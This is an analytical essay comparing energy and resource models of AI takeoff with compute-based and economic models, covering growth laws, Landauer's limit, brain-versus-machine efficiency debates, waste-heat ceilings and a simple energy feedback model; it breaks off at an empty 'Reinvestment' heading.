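# Energy and resource models of AI takeoff, compared with compute-based and economic models

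## Takeoff, growth laws and three ways to model them

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from automating some human work to far exceeding human ability. Researchers disagree about whether it would last months, years or decades. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) argues that a rapid acceleration would probably speed up the processes that create risk more than the safety research and public deliberation that reduce it. It would also widen the gap between a leading AI system and a rival a few months behind.

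The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who imagined teaching a machine its own construction and asking it to design a larger and far more economical one (Good 1962). He developed this into an argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). A machine that far surpassed people in every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design even better ones. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Later models of takeoff mostly quantify some version of this loop.

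Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, dispute that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. It might not if each improvement makes the next one harder to find, or if the self-improvement loop runs short of something the machines cannot supply. The speed of takeoff then depends on the strength of the loop, which they consider hard to estimate because so many inputs and possible bottlenecks affect it.

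Some of the disagreement about takeoff speed is only about which period to measure, so two people could expect the same events and still report different speeds. Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, counts the years from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. In his book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom measures from a later point, human-level AI, to superintelligence.

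### What is supposed to grow

Modellers also differ over the quantity they track. The usual candidates are capability, effective compute, economic output and energy use.

Capability is what an AI system can do. One common measure is the length of task a system can complete, in human working time. But capability has no natural scale, and the choice of scale can change the shape of the growth curve. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard chess rating. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, and the same programs have improved exponentially on that measure.

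Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Engineers count physical computation in floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. In Davidson's example, one operation with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software.

Economic output is the value of the goods and services an economy produces in a year, which statisticians report as gross domestic product (GDP).

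Power is the rate of energy use, measured in watts (joules per second). Energy is power multiplied by time, measured in joules or watt-hours. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (Damon Binder, 2026) puts the power draw of a server with eight AI chips at about 12 kilowatts. Running continuously for a year (8,760 hours), the server would consume about 105,000 kilowatt-hours. This excludes its embodied energy, which is the energy used to make it, including mining, refining and manufacturing.

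Effective compute can double while energy use and GDP barely change. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. A computing cluster that kept the same chips and power supply throughout would have doubled its effective compute for that one task about every nine months, while its energy use stayed flat. This measure is narrow, and Cunningham and colleagues note that a fuller one would include performance on downstream tasks and how algorithmic gains vary with scale. GDP might not grow much either. Davidson sees this as a drawback of timing takeoff by GDP growth, since bottlenecks could mean that explosive gains in capability have little effect on output, or a very delayed one.

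Binder imagines the opposite case, in which robots and AI systems copy today's factories using today's technology. Output and energy use then double together without any change in the algorithms.

### The growth law

Much of the argument about speed fits into one equation:

dX/dt = aX^p

X is the quantity the modeller chooses, dX/dt is the amount it gains per unit of time, and a sets the overall pace. The exponent p expresses the returns, so a 1% rise in X raises dX/dt by about p%. Dividing both sides by X gives the proportional growth rate, aX^(p−1). The shape of growth depends on whether this rate falls, stays constant or rises as X gets bigger.

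Suppose X grows according to dX/dt = aX^p, where a is a positive constant. If p is below 1, the proportional growth rate falls as X grows, so each doubling takes longer than the last. If p equals 1, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If p is above 1, the rate rises as X grows, so each doubling takes less time than the last, and under the formula X reaches infinity at a definite date, called a finite-time singularity. If g is today's proportional growth rate per year, that date is 1/((p−1)g) years away.

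Here is the same starting point, X = 1 and growth of 10% a year, under three values of p:

| Years elapsed | p = 1/2 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 20 | 4.00 | 7.39 | none: singularity at year 10 |

After one year the three curves lie within 1% of each other, so they would be hard to tell apart from a short, noisy record. But by the tenth year they describe very different outcomes.

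For exponential growth, the doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, divided by the growth rate. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. Binder's calculations for a fully automated economy give rates near 0.8 a year, for a doubling time of about 0.87 years, or a little over ten months. These rates compound continuously, so an economy growing at 0.8 a year multiplies by about 2.2 over twelve months. Adding 80% would give a factor of only 1.8, though the difference between the two methods is negligible at 3%.

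In the p = 2 column, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes five years, the second two and a half, and the infinite series of doublings takes ten years in total. Growth whose doubling time keeps shrinking is called superexponential, and it does not have to end in a singularity. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued, the measure would outgrow any exponential but still be finite on every date. He adds that each cycle of a real feedback loop takes some time, called its generation time, and that a singularity requires this time to shrink towards zero.

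### When a formula reaches infinity

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects the modelled quantity to become infinite. If a formula for a physical quantity such as energy, machines or people has a singularity at some date, the formula must fail before then, because some effect it leaves out will dominate.

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a growth law with p very close to 2 to historical estimates of world population. The curve went to infinity in 2026. The exact date they gave, Friday, 13 November, was a joke (it was von Foerster's birthday), but the fit was serious. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, repeated the exercise with data up to 2023 and found that the same type of curve describes the years from 1700 to 2000 well, with the singularity moved to 2030. After 2000 the real population fell below the curve.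 When the 2026 date came, IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026) reported that the 1960 model had projected more than 25 billion people by 2020, compared with a United Nations estimate of about 8.2 billion for 2024.

The change appeared in the population growth rate long before it appeared in the total. According to IBTimes UK, growth peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963, but the population fell below the formula's prediction only around 1993, thirty years later. The formula failed because fertility fell, and it had no term for fertility.

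People could know that the curve had to fail without knowing what would replace it. Yakovenko's replacement has population peaking at 8.23 billion in 2030. The United Nations already puts the population at about 8.3 billion and forecasts a peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to a German newspaper report, WNOZ's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*. Yakovenko used World Bank numbers, which run slightly lower, but that explains only part of the gap and not the roughly fifty-year difference in the date of the peak.

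A growth law that must eventually fail can still be useful before it does. Suppose the p = 2 law in the table above breaks down five weeks before its singularity. By then X has grown a hundredfold, and the law has described all of that growth correctly. Ord defends singular models of AI on these grounds, arguing that they may fit for only a short time but still cover a very large range of capability.

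He also points out an exception to the rule that infinity is impossible. If X is the average time between a system's mistakes on some kind of task, X becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes, which only means that accuracy has reached 100%. A singularity in a capability score may therefore be harmless or only mean that the test has become too easy, but neither explanation works for a singularity in energy use.

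### Bottlenecks and substitution

The growth law treats p as a constant for convenience. Cunningham and colleagues warn that self-accelerating progress may not keep accelerating, because a slow-growing input can begin to hold back the rest. That input could be human researchers, data or chips.

How much a scarce input limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. When the elasticity is zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers before self-driving vehicles. As it approaches infinity, either input can fully replace the other.

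The scarce input eventually limits output if the elasticity is below 1, but not if it is 1 or higher. Suppose one unit of machines and one unit of human labour, with equal weight in production, make one unit of output. If machines then increase 100-fold while labour stays fixed, the standard formula gives about 30 units of output at an elasticity of 2 and 10 units at an elasticity of 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, output almost doubles, and adding more machines can never raise it above 2 units.

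### Three kinds of model

Modellers have applied these ideas to different drivers, but the resulting schools overlap. Davidson takes his equations for research progress from growth theory, and Binder uses the input-output tables that governments compile for economic statistics.

A resource-throughput model treats takeoff as a physical process. Machines capture energy and turn materials into goods, including more machines, and growth depends on flows of energy and materials and on how fast physical capital can reproduce itself. Binder starts from a world where AI and robots have already replaced human labour, holds technology fixed, and asks how fast the mines, factories and power stations could reproduce. He regards the result as conservative because the calculation excludes any further gains in machine intelligence.

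In compute-based models, effective compute is the driver, and capability is inferred from it. The link between the two is held fixed, so a given amount of effective compute gives the same level of capability whether it came from more chips or from better algorithms. This works only while progress consists of improving and scaling up the current type of system. Some authors also hold hardware constant to test whether better algorithms alone could make progress accelerate, a scenario known as a software intelligence explosion.

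Economic growth models begin with a production function, an equation that gives output from the quantities of labour, capital and ideas. Growth comes from accumulating those inputs, and AI matters because it can do the work people do, including finding new ideas. The form of the equation stays fixed, as do its elasticities in most versions. Using this approach, Cunningham and colleagues also hold human labour and training compute constant and ask whether AI progress would still speed up. The simplest growth models leave out energy and materials, which can therefore limit growth only through the price or quantity of capital.

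## How much intelligence a given energy supply can support

Resource-throughput models count energy, and compute-based models count effective compute. An identity connects the two:

effective compute per second = power × hardware efficiency × algorithmic efficiency

Hardware efficiency is the number of floating-point operations a machine performs per joule, so the product of the first two factors is physical computation per second. Replacing power with energy in the identity gives the total effective compute of a training run.

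Calculating a ceiling on intelligence from an energy supply therefore also requires assumptions about how far the other two factors can rise. Most disputes about energy and superintelligence are about those two factors.

Because the factors multiply, their growth rates add. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 AI supercomputers and fits trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they entered service between 2019 and early 2025. Peak performance grew 2.5-fold a year and power 2.0-fold. The continuous growth rates are ln 2.5 = 0.92 and ln 2.0 = 0.69, so extra power accounted for about three quarters of the growth in performance and more efficient hardware for the rest.

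Pilz and colleagues also estimated hardware efficiency directly and found that it grew 1.34-fold a year, or 0.29 in natural logarithms. Adding this to 0.69 gives 0.98, slightly more than 0.92, because they fitted each trend separately to noisy data. Comparing the leading systems of 2019 and 2025 gives a similar split between power and efficiency. Summit, the leading system in 2019, needed 13 megawatts. xAI's Colossus, the leading system in March 2025, needed about 300 megawatts and had over 50 times the performance. Power therefore rose 23-fold, which accounts for about 80% of the performance gain on a logarithmic scale.

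These figures leave out algorithmic progress. On the narrow GPT-2 measure from the previous section, algorithmic efficiency rose 700-fold in seven years, a growth rate of 0.94 a year. If that rate held for AI in general, effective compute would have grown at about 1.86 a year, and increases in power would have accounted for a little over a third of that growth.

### The thermodynamic floor

Hardware efficiency has a physical limit, at least for ordinary computers. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer proved that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this minimum is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3.5 × 10^20 bits.

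A computer operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one erases 8 bits. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, allow 10 erasures per operation to cover the intermediate steps, which gives a limit of about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. They put today's best efficiency at about 10^13, roughly 6.5 orders of magnitude below the limit. The Colossus data centre reached only about 7 × 10^11, a little over seven orders of magnitude below the limit, though that figure is for 16-bit precision and includes cooling and networking.

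A reversible computer, which never erases information, would not be subject to Landauer's limit. But its heat output approaches zero only as it becomes very slow, and correcting errors and preparing fresh memory both involve erasure.

The same accounting also applies to learning, measured as the number of bits a system learns about its environment per joule it gives off as heat. A machine with finite memory must eventually erase old records to store new ones, so over a full cycle it can learn at most about 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule at room temperature. Quantum computers face the same bound, because they have to reset their components and measure their results. The bound holds only if the energy needed to produce blank memory is counted. If blank memory comes from outside and that energy is left out, the ratio has no upper limit. A similar measure divides a system's influence over future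 events, also in bits, by the energy it uses, but neither ratio measures intelligence itself.

In *Photons = Tokens*, Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026) apply this physics to language models. They estimate that a model uses about 1.8 joules to produce a token, a fragment of text that is usually three or four characters long. Erasing the 12 bits they assign to a token would take only 3.4 × 10^−20 joules. They conclude that current systems use about 5 × 10^19 times the theoretical minimum energy.

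That comparison overstates what better chips could do, because the floor includes the energy needed to erase a token but not the energy needed to work out which token to write, which takes about 10^12 operations. If each operation involves 10 erasures, the floor for the whole calculation is about 3 × 10^−8 joules, and the gap shrinks to nearly eight orders of magnitude. The other twelve orders of magnitude in savings could come only from algorithms that need fewer operations.

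Litowitz and colleagues also calculate how many tokens an electricity supply could produce, using the upper projection of 326 terawatt-hours for AI in the United States in 2028. At 1.8 joules per token, that would produce 6.5 × 10^17 tokens a year, or 225,000 a day for every person on Earth. They estimate that actual use in mid-2024 was about 125 tokens per person per day.

On the same assumptions, the 65 terawatt-hours that American AI systems used in 2024 could have produced 44,500 tokens per person per day. They infer that a shortage of installed hardware, not of energy, limited output. But AI systems had already used that electricity. Some of it went to training and to AI that does not generate text, and the estimates of token output or energy per token may also be wrong. Dividing all 65 terawatt-hours by the estimated world token output gives about 640 joules per token, over 350 times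 their figure. Estimates of world output by mid-2025 were ten to a hundred times higher, so actual energy use per token was probably well below 640 joules.

### Counting human equivalents

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level intelligence is possible at that power. A machine might need much more or, in principle, less.

One way to estimate a machine's power needs is to start from the number of operations it must perform. Davidson and colleagues put a human lifetime of learning at about 10^24 operations. Spread over 30 years, that is about 10^15 operations a second, which would take 1.5 kilowatts at the efficiency of Colossus.

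Energy use per token gives another estimate of the power a human-equivalent system would need. Jacob Cannell, who writes about neuroscience and machine learning, puts the speed of human thought at about 10 tokens a second in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023). A model writing at that pace would draw 18 watts at 1.8 joules per token, or 6.4 kilowatts at 640 joules per token. An assumption of 1 kilowatt per human-equivalent system falls within this range, though these figures do not show that such a system exists.

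World electricity consumption was about 27,700 terawatt-hours in 2024, if data centres' 415 terawatt-hours made up 1.5% of it. Spread over 8,760 hours, this is an average of 3.2 terawatts. Dividing by the power each system needs gives the number that could run continuously:

| Power supply | Systems at 1 kW each | Systems at 20 W each |
|---|---|---|
| All world electricity (3.2 TW) | 3.2 billion | 160 billion |
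| A tenth of world electricity | 320 million | 16 billion |
| One large power station (1 GW) | 1 million | 50 million |

A system that runs around the clock works more than four times the hours of a full-time employee. If each system uses 1 kilowatt, the world's electricity could support as many working hours as about 14 billion full-time employees, which is more than the human population.

The table shows how many minds an energy supply could support, not how intelligent they would be. A surgeon's brain uses about as much power as an apprentice's, and nobody knows how much more power a single system would need as it surpassed human ability.

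### The argument that energy rules out superintelligence

Some authors think the true requirement is so large that calculations like this one are beside the point. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that a superintelligence is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future on present types of computer, mainly because of the energy it would need. Their premises are:

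1. Intelligence comes from a very large number of computations. A machine can equal a person only if it performs computations of similar complexity at a similar rate, and clever programming offers no shortcut.
2. Detailed brain simulations show what those computations cost on chips. The Blue Brain Project in Switzerland used 270 kilowatts to simulate 10 million neurons of a mouse's cortex. Scaled up by the number of neurons, a human brain would need 2.7 gigawatts, against the 12 watts that they assume for a real one.
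3. The simulation ran about 30,000 times slower than a living brain, so a fair comparison multiplies the gap by 30,000. They arrive at a relative efficiency of 2.7 × 10^13 in the brain's favour.
4. A superintelligence must outdo humanity as a whole, or about 8 billion brains working together.
5. It must do so by a factor of at least three, because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of ours.

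They combine these in what they call the Erasi equation, short for "Energy Requirement for Artificial SuperIntelligence":

power needed = power per brain × relative efficiency × number of brains × margin

With their values, this is 12 W × 2.7 × 10^13 × 8 × 10^9 × 3, or about 7.8 × 10^24 watts, roughly 2% of the Sun's output. A machine that had to outdo only one person would need 9.7 × 10^14 watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

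Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives 2.25 × 10^8, not the stated 9 × 10^8. Correcting this error lowers both results by a factor of four, which hardly matters at this scale.

The result depends almost entirely on the relative efficiency of machines and brains. If machines were as efficient as brains, that term would be 1, and a system with three times the brainpower of humanity would need 288 gigawatts, about 9% of world electricity. The conclusion therefore depends on whether the energy needed to simulate neurons is a good guide to the energy needed for intelligence.

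Anders Sandberg's *Energetics of the brain and AI* disputes an argument by the physicist Lawrence Krauss that has the same form as Stiefel and Coggan's. Krauss estimated that a computer with the capability of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts. The brain uses about 10 watts, so computers would have to become 10^12 times more efficient to match it. That is about 40 doublings, which would take 120 years at three years each.

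Sandberg replies that computing efficiency doubles every 1.57 years, which would cut the wait to about 63 years. That rate has not held for AI hardware, where Pilz and colleagues measured a 1.34-fold annual gain, or a doubling every 2.4 years. Sandberg's main objection, which doesn't depend on the doubling time, is that it is a mistake to assume a machine and a person need the same amount of computation for the same task.

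Part of the difference comes from the level of detail. The Hodgkin-Huxley model of a neuron, which tracks the electric currents through its membrane, takes about 1,200 operations to simulate a millisecond. A simpler model by Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 and may still reproduce the behaviour that matters. Sandberg thinks special-purpose chips could save one or two further orders of magnitude. He also notes that a computer can sort a list of a thousand items almost instantly, while a person needs about an hour because the human mind handles each item through a slow, general process that the task does not require.

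Sandberg adds that one can get any energy requirement one likes by assuming a number of operations per second for the brain. Published estimates of that number vary widely enough to support his point. At the efficiency of Colossus, 10^15 operations a second would require 1.5 kilowatts. The median of the estimates collected by the research group AI Impacts, 10^18, would require 1.5 megawatts, and the 10^22 that Sandberg once used to be on the safe side would require 15 gigawatts.

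Stiefel and Coggan anticipate part of this objection. They accept that a machine need not copy the brain's exact structure, and that leaving out biological detail might save a factor of 1,000. But they maintain that the amount of computation must stay the same, and they do not count success in limited domains, such as producing text, as evidence of human-level intelligence.

Better chips have done little to close the efficiency gap. At 1.34-fold a year, hardware would need more than a century to become 2.7 × 10^13 times more efficient. The stronger evidence against their argument comes from software. Their equation implies that matching one human brain takes about 3 × 10^14 watts, while a language model can write at the speed of human thought on somewhere between 18 watts and a few kilowatts. Writing is only part of what a brain does, but the rest would have to use at least ten orders of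 magnitude more power for their figure to be right. The 700-fold algorithmic gain on the GPT-2 task is also hard to reconcile with their first premise, which rules out such shortcuts.

The argument does support the narrower conclusion that anyone who tried to build a superintelligence by simulating billions of brains in biological detail would run out of energy long before finishing.

### Whether energy caps a fast takeoff

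In a more careful argument, Cannell expects machines to surpass people but doubts that an AI with a fixed energy supply could become vastly more capable just by redesigning itself. He is responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that a self-improving AI could quickly surpass humanity. Yudkowsky claims that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than thermodynamics requires, which would leave an AI much room to improve.

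Cannell thinks conventional computers have little room to improve on the brain's energy efficiency. He says it is a mistake to compare a synapse to a switch that flips one bit, because a synapse multiplies and adds analogue signals, which takes far more energy. Sending signals between distant parts of the brain also takes energy. Chipmakers are approaching the limits of miniaturisation, yet brains are still more efficient, which would be surprising if evolution had left them a million times less efficient than they could be.

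He is similarly sceptical about software. He thinks the basic learning method is fairly simple, and that intelligence comes mostly from the amount of computation used in training. If he is right about both hardware and software, a self-improving AI soon runs out of easy gains and has to acquire more chips and power to keep growing.

The brain's efficiency depends on what counts as an operation. At body temperature, Landauer's limit allows about 6.7 × 10^21 bit erasures a second on 20 watts. Sandberg gives 1.6 × 10^22 because he uses a value for the limit that is less than half the correct one. He compares the brain with this limit in two ways.

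One method treats each synapse as a small Hodgkin-Huxley model that performs 1.2 million operations a second. The brain has about 8 × 10^14 synapses, so Landauer's limit allows each one about 8 million erasures a second. If each operation takes several erasures, the brain would be about as efficient as physics permits, which supports Cannell. The other method counts the information that neurons actually lose, about one bit per spike. Erasing that information at the limit would take only 3 × 10^−10 watts, which puts the brain's power use almost eleven orders of magnitude above the limit, a larger gap than even Yudkowsky claims. Physics alone doesn't determine which method is right.

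Commenters on Cannell's post pointed out that even if he is right about the brain, a machine can be much larger than one. A bird may use less energy per mile than a jet, but the jet flies faster and carries passengers. An AI company could likewise accept poor efficiency and build a brain the size of a factory. According to one commenter, Cannell agreed that energy would not tightly constrain the first human-level systems, though he expected it to become a growing share of their cost.

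As the table above shows, hardware that only matched the brain's efficiency could still run 50 million human equivalents on one large power station, and 16 billion on a tenth of the world's electricity. A takeoff that stopped there would still create a workforce larger than humanity, whose members could copy skills from one another. Cannell's argument is better evidence about what would happen afterwards. If hardware stopped at the brain's efficiency and software had little left to gain, effective compute could grow only as fast as the power supply, and resource-throughput models would describe the rest of the takeoff.

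### How much room is left

Davidson and colleagues, writing for the research organisation Forethought, take the opposite view of software. They estimate how far each part of AI progress could go before reaching effective physical limits, ignoring regulation and other human constraints. They call their work a rough research note and say they are not very confident in it.

| Source of growth | Estimated room (orders of magnitude) |
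|---|---|
| Better software | about 13, possibly more |
| Better chips | about 6 |
| More chips, powered by energy captured on Earth | about 5 |
| More chips, powered by the whole output of the Sun | about 9 more |

The estimates add up to 24 orders of magnitude on Earth and 33 with the Sun's full output.

The software estimate starts from a hypothetical GPT-6 trained with 10^29 operations. If each operation were as useful as one in a human brain, this would be 10^5 times what a person needs for a lifetime of learning. Matching human efficiency would thus improve software efficiency by five orders of magnitude. The estimate adds another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude because a person spends little time in focused study, most human learning material could be better, and evolution had to build brains out of cells. The total is 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13.

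Cannell would dispute even the first five. He thinks networks trained with about as much computation as a brain uses in 30 years (10^23 to 10^25 operations) already capture much of human intelligence. GPT-4 was trained on perhaps a thousand lifetimes of text, which he explains as a trade-off, since the same computation can train a very large network on one lifetime of experience or a much smaller one on many. If he is right, the largest entry in the table is also the least certain.

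The current approach to chipmaking can provide about two of the six orders of magnitude for chips. The other four require new technology that comes close to Landauer's limit.

The five orders of magnitude for chip production come from multiplying two factors. Davidson and colleagues estimate that AI chips use 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity and suppose that this share could rise 100-fold, to between 10% and 30%. They then assume that solar power on Earth could increase the economy's energy capture about 3,000-fold. The product is 300,000, or 5.5 orders of magnitude, which they round down to 5.

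AI's share of the world's electricity has risen since those estimates. Litowitz and colleagues report that AI used 53 to 76 terawatt-hours in the United States in 2024, and that the country hosts 50% to 60% of the world's AI computing. This implies a world total of roughly 90 to 150 terawatt-hours, or about 0.3% to 0.55% of the world's electricity. If American use has followed the projections they cite for 2028, AI's share in 2026 is probably between 0.6% and 0.9%.

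A rise from 0.75% to between 10% and 30% is a factor of only 13 to 40. Multiplying this by the 3,000-fold growth in total energy gives 40,000 to 120,000, or 4.6 to 5.1 orders of magnitude. However, the original calculation multiplies a share of electricity by the growth in total energy. Electricity is only about 16% of world energy use, so if the new solar panels delivered all their energy as electricity, the electricity supply would grow nearly 20,000-fold. This adds 0.8 orders of magnitude, which roughly offsets the smaller rise in share.

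The solar factor matters far more than AI's current share. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts world energy demand at 633 exajoules a year and the sunlight reaching the Earth at 5.47 million exajoules, about 8,600 times as much. Capturing 3,000 times today's energy would require converting about 35% of all that sunlight, including what falls on the oceans and what clouds reflect into space. This is a reasonable physical ceiling, but it gives little indication of what anyone would build.

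*Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (Hein and Rudelle, 2020) uses a practical limit of 200,000 to 1 million terawatt-hours of renewable energy a year, which allows for competing uses of land. That is 7 to 36 times current electricity use. Replacing the factor of 3,000 with 7 to 36 reduces the room for chip production to grow on Earth from five orders of magnitude to two or three. Advanced robots might make it practical to cover deserts and oceans with solar panels, though energy payback time would limit how quickly they could do it.

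### Waste heat

If fusion worked, fuel would not limit the energy supply. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the deuterium in seawater holds enough energy for about 25 billion years at today's rate of use. But *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) explains that nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The Earth can get rid of that heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to become warmer to radiate more.

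Hein and Rudelle use a simple formula for the effect:

warming = 114 kelvin × (heat from human activity ÷ sunlight reaching the Earth)

A rough check gives nearly the same constant. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so radiating 1% more heat requires a temperature 0.25% higher, or about 0.7 kelvin at the Earth's average of 288 kelvin. The planet absorbs only about 70% of incoming sunlight, so heat equal to 1% of incoming sunlight raises the temperature by about 1 kelvin.

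In 2017 human energy use was about 0.011% of incoming sunlight, which implies 0.012 kelvin of warming from waste heat. Hein and Rudelle assume that the economy could not keep growing beyond 7 kelvin of total warming. If greenhouse gases account for 2 kelvin, waste heat can add another 5. By their formula, this allows about 400 times the energy use of 2017.

They also convert the energy limit into GDP, using a curve fitted to data from 1960 to 2015 in which output rises with the 1.48th power of energy. This gives a limit of about 7,000 times the world's 2017 output, which growth of 2% a year would reach in 447 years. If greenhouse gases cause 5 kelvin of warming, the limit falls to about 1,800 times 2017 output. The energy limit is more reliable than the GDP limit, which requires a relationship from 55 years of data to hold for centuries.

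The 400-fold limit applies to fusion, fission and solar power beamed down from space, all of which add heat to the Earth. Hein and Rudelle assume that solar panels and wind turbines on the ground add none, because the Earth would have absorbed that energy anyway. This is reasonable for a modest number of panels, but panels also absorb light that pale ground would have reflected. By the same formula, the planet would warm by 1.1 kelvin for each extra 1% of incoming sunlight it absorbed. A 3,000-fold expansion of solar power could therefore reach the heat limit too.

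Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, expect heat to become the main bottleneck for AI within decades, ahead of data or capital. Their model subtracts the energy that AI saves elsewhere from the energy it uses. In their example, planning routes for the world's 40,000 or so large ships might take tens of thousands of kilowatt-hours of computing and save tens of thousands of tonnes of fuel. They think that as AI spreads, cheaper production will increase demand until computing uses more energy than it saves. They also warn that the climate could shift abruptly, and sooner than a linear formula such as Hein and Rudelle's would predict.

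They never put a number on the planetary limit, and Hein and Rudelle's figures suggest that their timing is too early. If AI used about 200 terawatt-hours in 2026, its heat warmed the Earth by about 0.00002 kelvin. Its energy use would have to grow more than 300,000-fold to warm the Earth by 5 kelvin. This would take about 85 years at a growth rate of 0.15 a year, which Nachtrieb and Smith give for AI's electricity demand. It would take about 18 years if AI's total energy use doubled every year, as the power use of leading supercomputers did. But at that pace, AI would need as much electricity as the whole world uses today after about seven years, so power supply would become a problem well before heat.

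Computing in space would avoid the Earth's heat limit, provided that the energy was used there and not beamed down. The last nine orders of magnitude in Forethought's estimate therefore require machines that operate off the planet. Those machines would still need cooling, and because space has no air or water to carry heat away, they would have to radiate it. Zhu and Zhu estimate that gigawatt-scale data centres in orbit would need radiators covering several square kilometres.

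## Growth as an energy feedback loop

Ceilings on energy limit how far growth can go, but the speed of the approach depends on a feedback loop, because power stations supply the energy to build more power stations. The simplest model of this loop, offered here as an illustration and not a forecast, is:

dP/dt = sP/τ

P is the power supply, and s is the share of it that goes into building new supply. The energy payback time, τ, is the time an energy system needs to produce the energy it took to build. If τ is one year, each new watt of supply takes one watt-year, or 8.76 kilowatt-hours, to build. If s is also 0.5, P grows at a rate of 0.5 per year and doubles every 1.4 years.

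The model assumes that energy is the only scarce input and that new equipment starts work at once and never wears out. All three assumptions make growth in the model faster than it would really be.

Now suppose that more power runs more computation, and the extra intelligence finds cheaper ways to build. Let τ fall in proportion to P^−0.2, so that each doubling of power cuts the payback time by 13%. The exponent is arbitrary. It turns the model into the growth law from the first section with p = 1.2, and the solution is:

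P = (1 − t/10)^−5

Here t is in years and P is a multiple of the starting supply.

| Year | P, payback time fixed | P, payback time falling | Payback time, if falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 365 days |
| 4 | 7.4 | 13 | 219 days |
| 6 | 20 | 98 | 146 days |
| 8 | 55 | 3,125 | 73 days |
| 9 | 90 | 100,000 | 37 days |
| 10 | 148 | infinite | 0 |

The payback time falls linearly and reaches zero in year 10, so the singularity requires machines that take no energy to build. The limit on Earth's sunlight ends the acceleration about two years earlier. Davidson and colleagues put this limit at roughly a 3,000-fold rise in energy capture, which is reached after about 8 years. At that point the payback time is still about 74 days, and power is doubling about every three and a half months.

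With a fixed payback time, the same 3,000-fold rise takes 16 years, so the feedback from intelligence halves the time needed. The feedback matters less if the ceiling is lower. A 36-fold rise, the top of the practical range for renewable electricity implied by Hein and Rudelle's figures, takes 5.1 years with the feedback and 7.2 years without it.

A minimum payback time also makes fairly little difference. If τ could never fall below half a year, growth would stop accelerating in year 5 and continue exponentially, reaching the 3,000-fold ceiling after 9.5 years. The share of power reinvested matters much more. If only 5% went into new supply, every date in the table would be ten times later, and reaching the ceiling would take 80 years.

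### A test for runaway capability

A ceiling on power doesn't necessarily stop growth in capability, since better algorithms could do more with the same supply. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, ask when capability itself could become infinite at a definite date. In their model, capability (I) grows with compute, data, energy and capital:

dI/dt = Φ(I) × Ψ

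Ψ is the effort put into improvement. It depends on those resources and on the efficiency of algorithms. Φ(I) is the capability that one unit of effort adds to a system at level I. If Φ rises with I, more capable systems gain more from the same effort.

If effort is constant at 1, a small capability gain dI takes time dI/Φ(I), so the total time to reach infinite capability is the integral of 1/Φ(I) from today's level to infinity. If this integral is infinite, a singularity is impossible because capability stays finite at every finite date. This is the Osgood criterion, a standard result about differential equations. It still applies when effort varies, provided that total effort over any finite period is finite.

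For the power model above, the integral of 1/(0.5P^1.2) from 1 to infinity is 10, so the singularity comes after 10 years. If P replaces P^1.2, the integral is infinite, because there are infinitely many doublings and each takes equally long. The test also works when Φ isn't a simple power of I. For example, growth reaches a singularity if Φ is I(ln I)², but if Φ is I ln I, it keeps accelerating without ever reaching one.

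Jafari and colleagues use this test to show that a limit on power can rule out a singularity. They multiply the highest rate of bit erasure that Landauer's limit allows by the most capability a system can gain per erased bit, which gives a maximum for Ψ. Memory and network bandwidth set similar maximums, and the lowest one applies. Once Ψ has a constant maximum, capability cannot become infinite in finite time if Φ passes the integral test, which it does whenever it grows at most linearly with I.

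This result depends mainly on the condition on Φ. If Φ were I², a system running on a fixed gigawatt would still reach infinite capability under the formula, because each erased bit would add more capability as the system improved. Bounded power therefore rules out a singularity only if the returns to capability are modest, which people who expect a software intelligence explosion dispute. The maximum is also very loose, because real hardware is far less efficient than Landauer's limit allows.

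### Reinvestment

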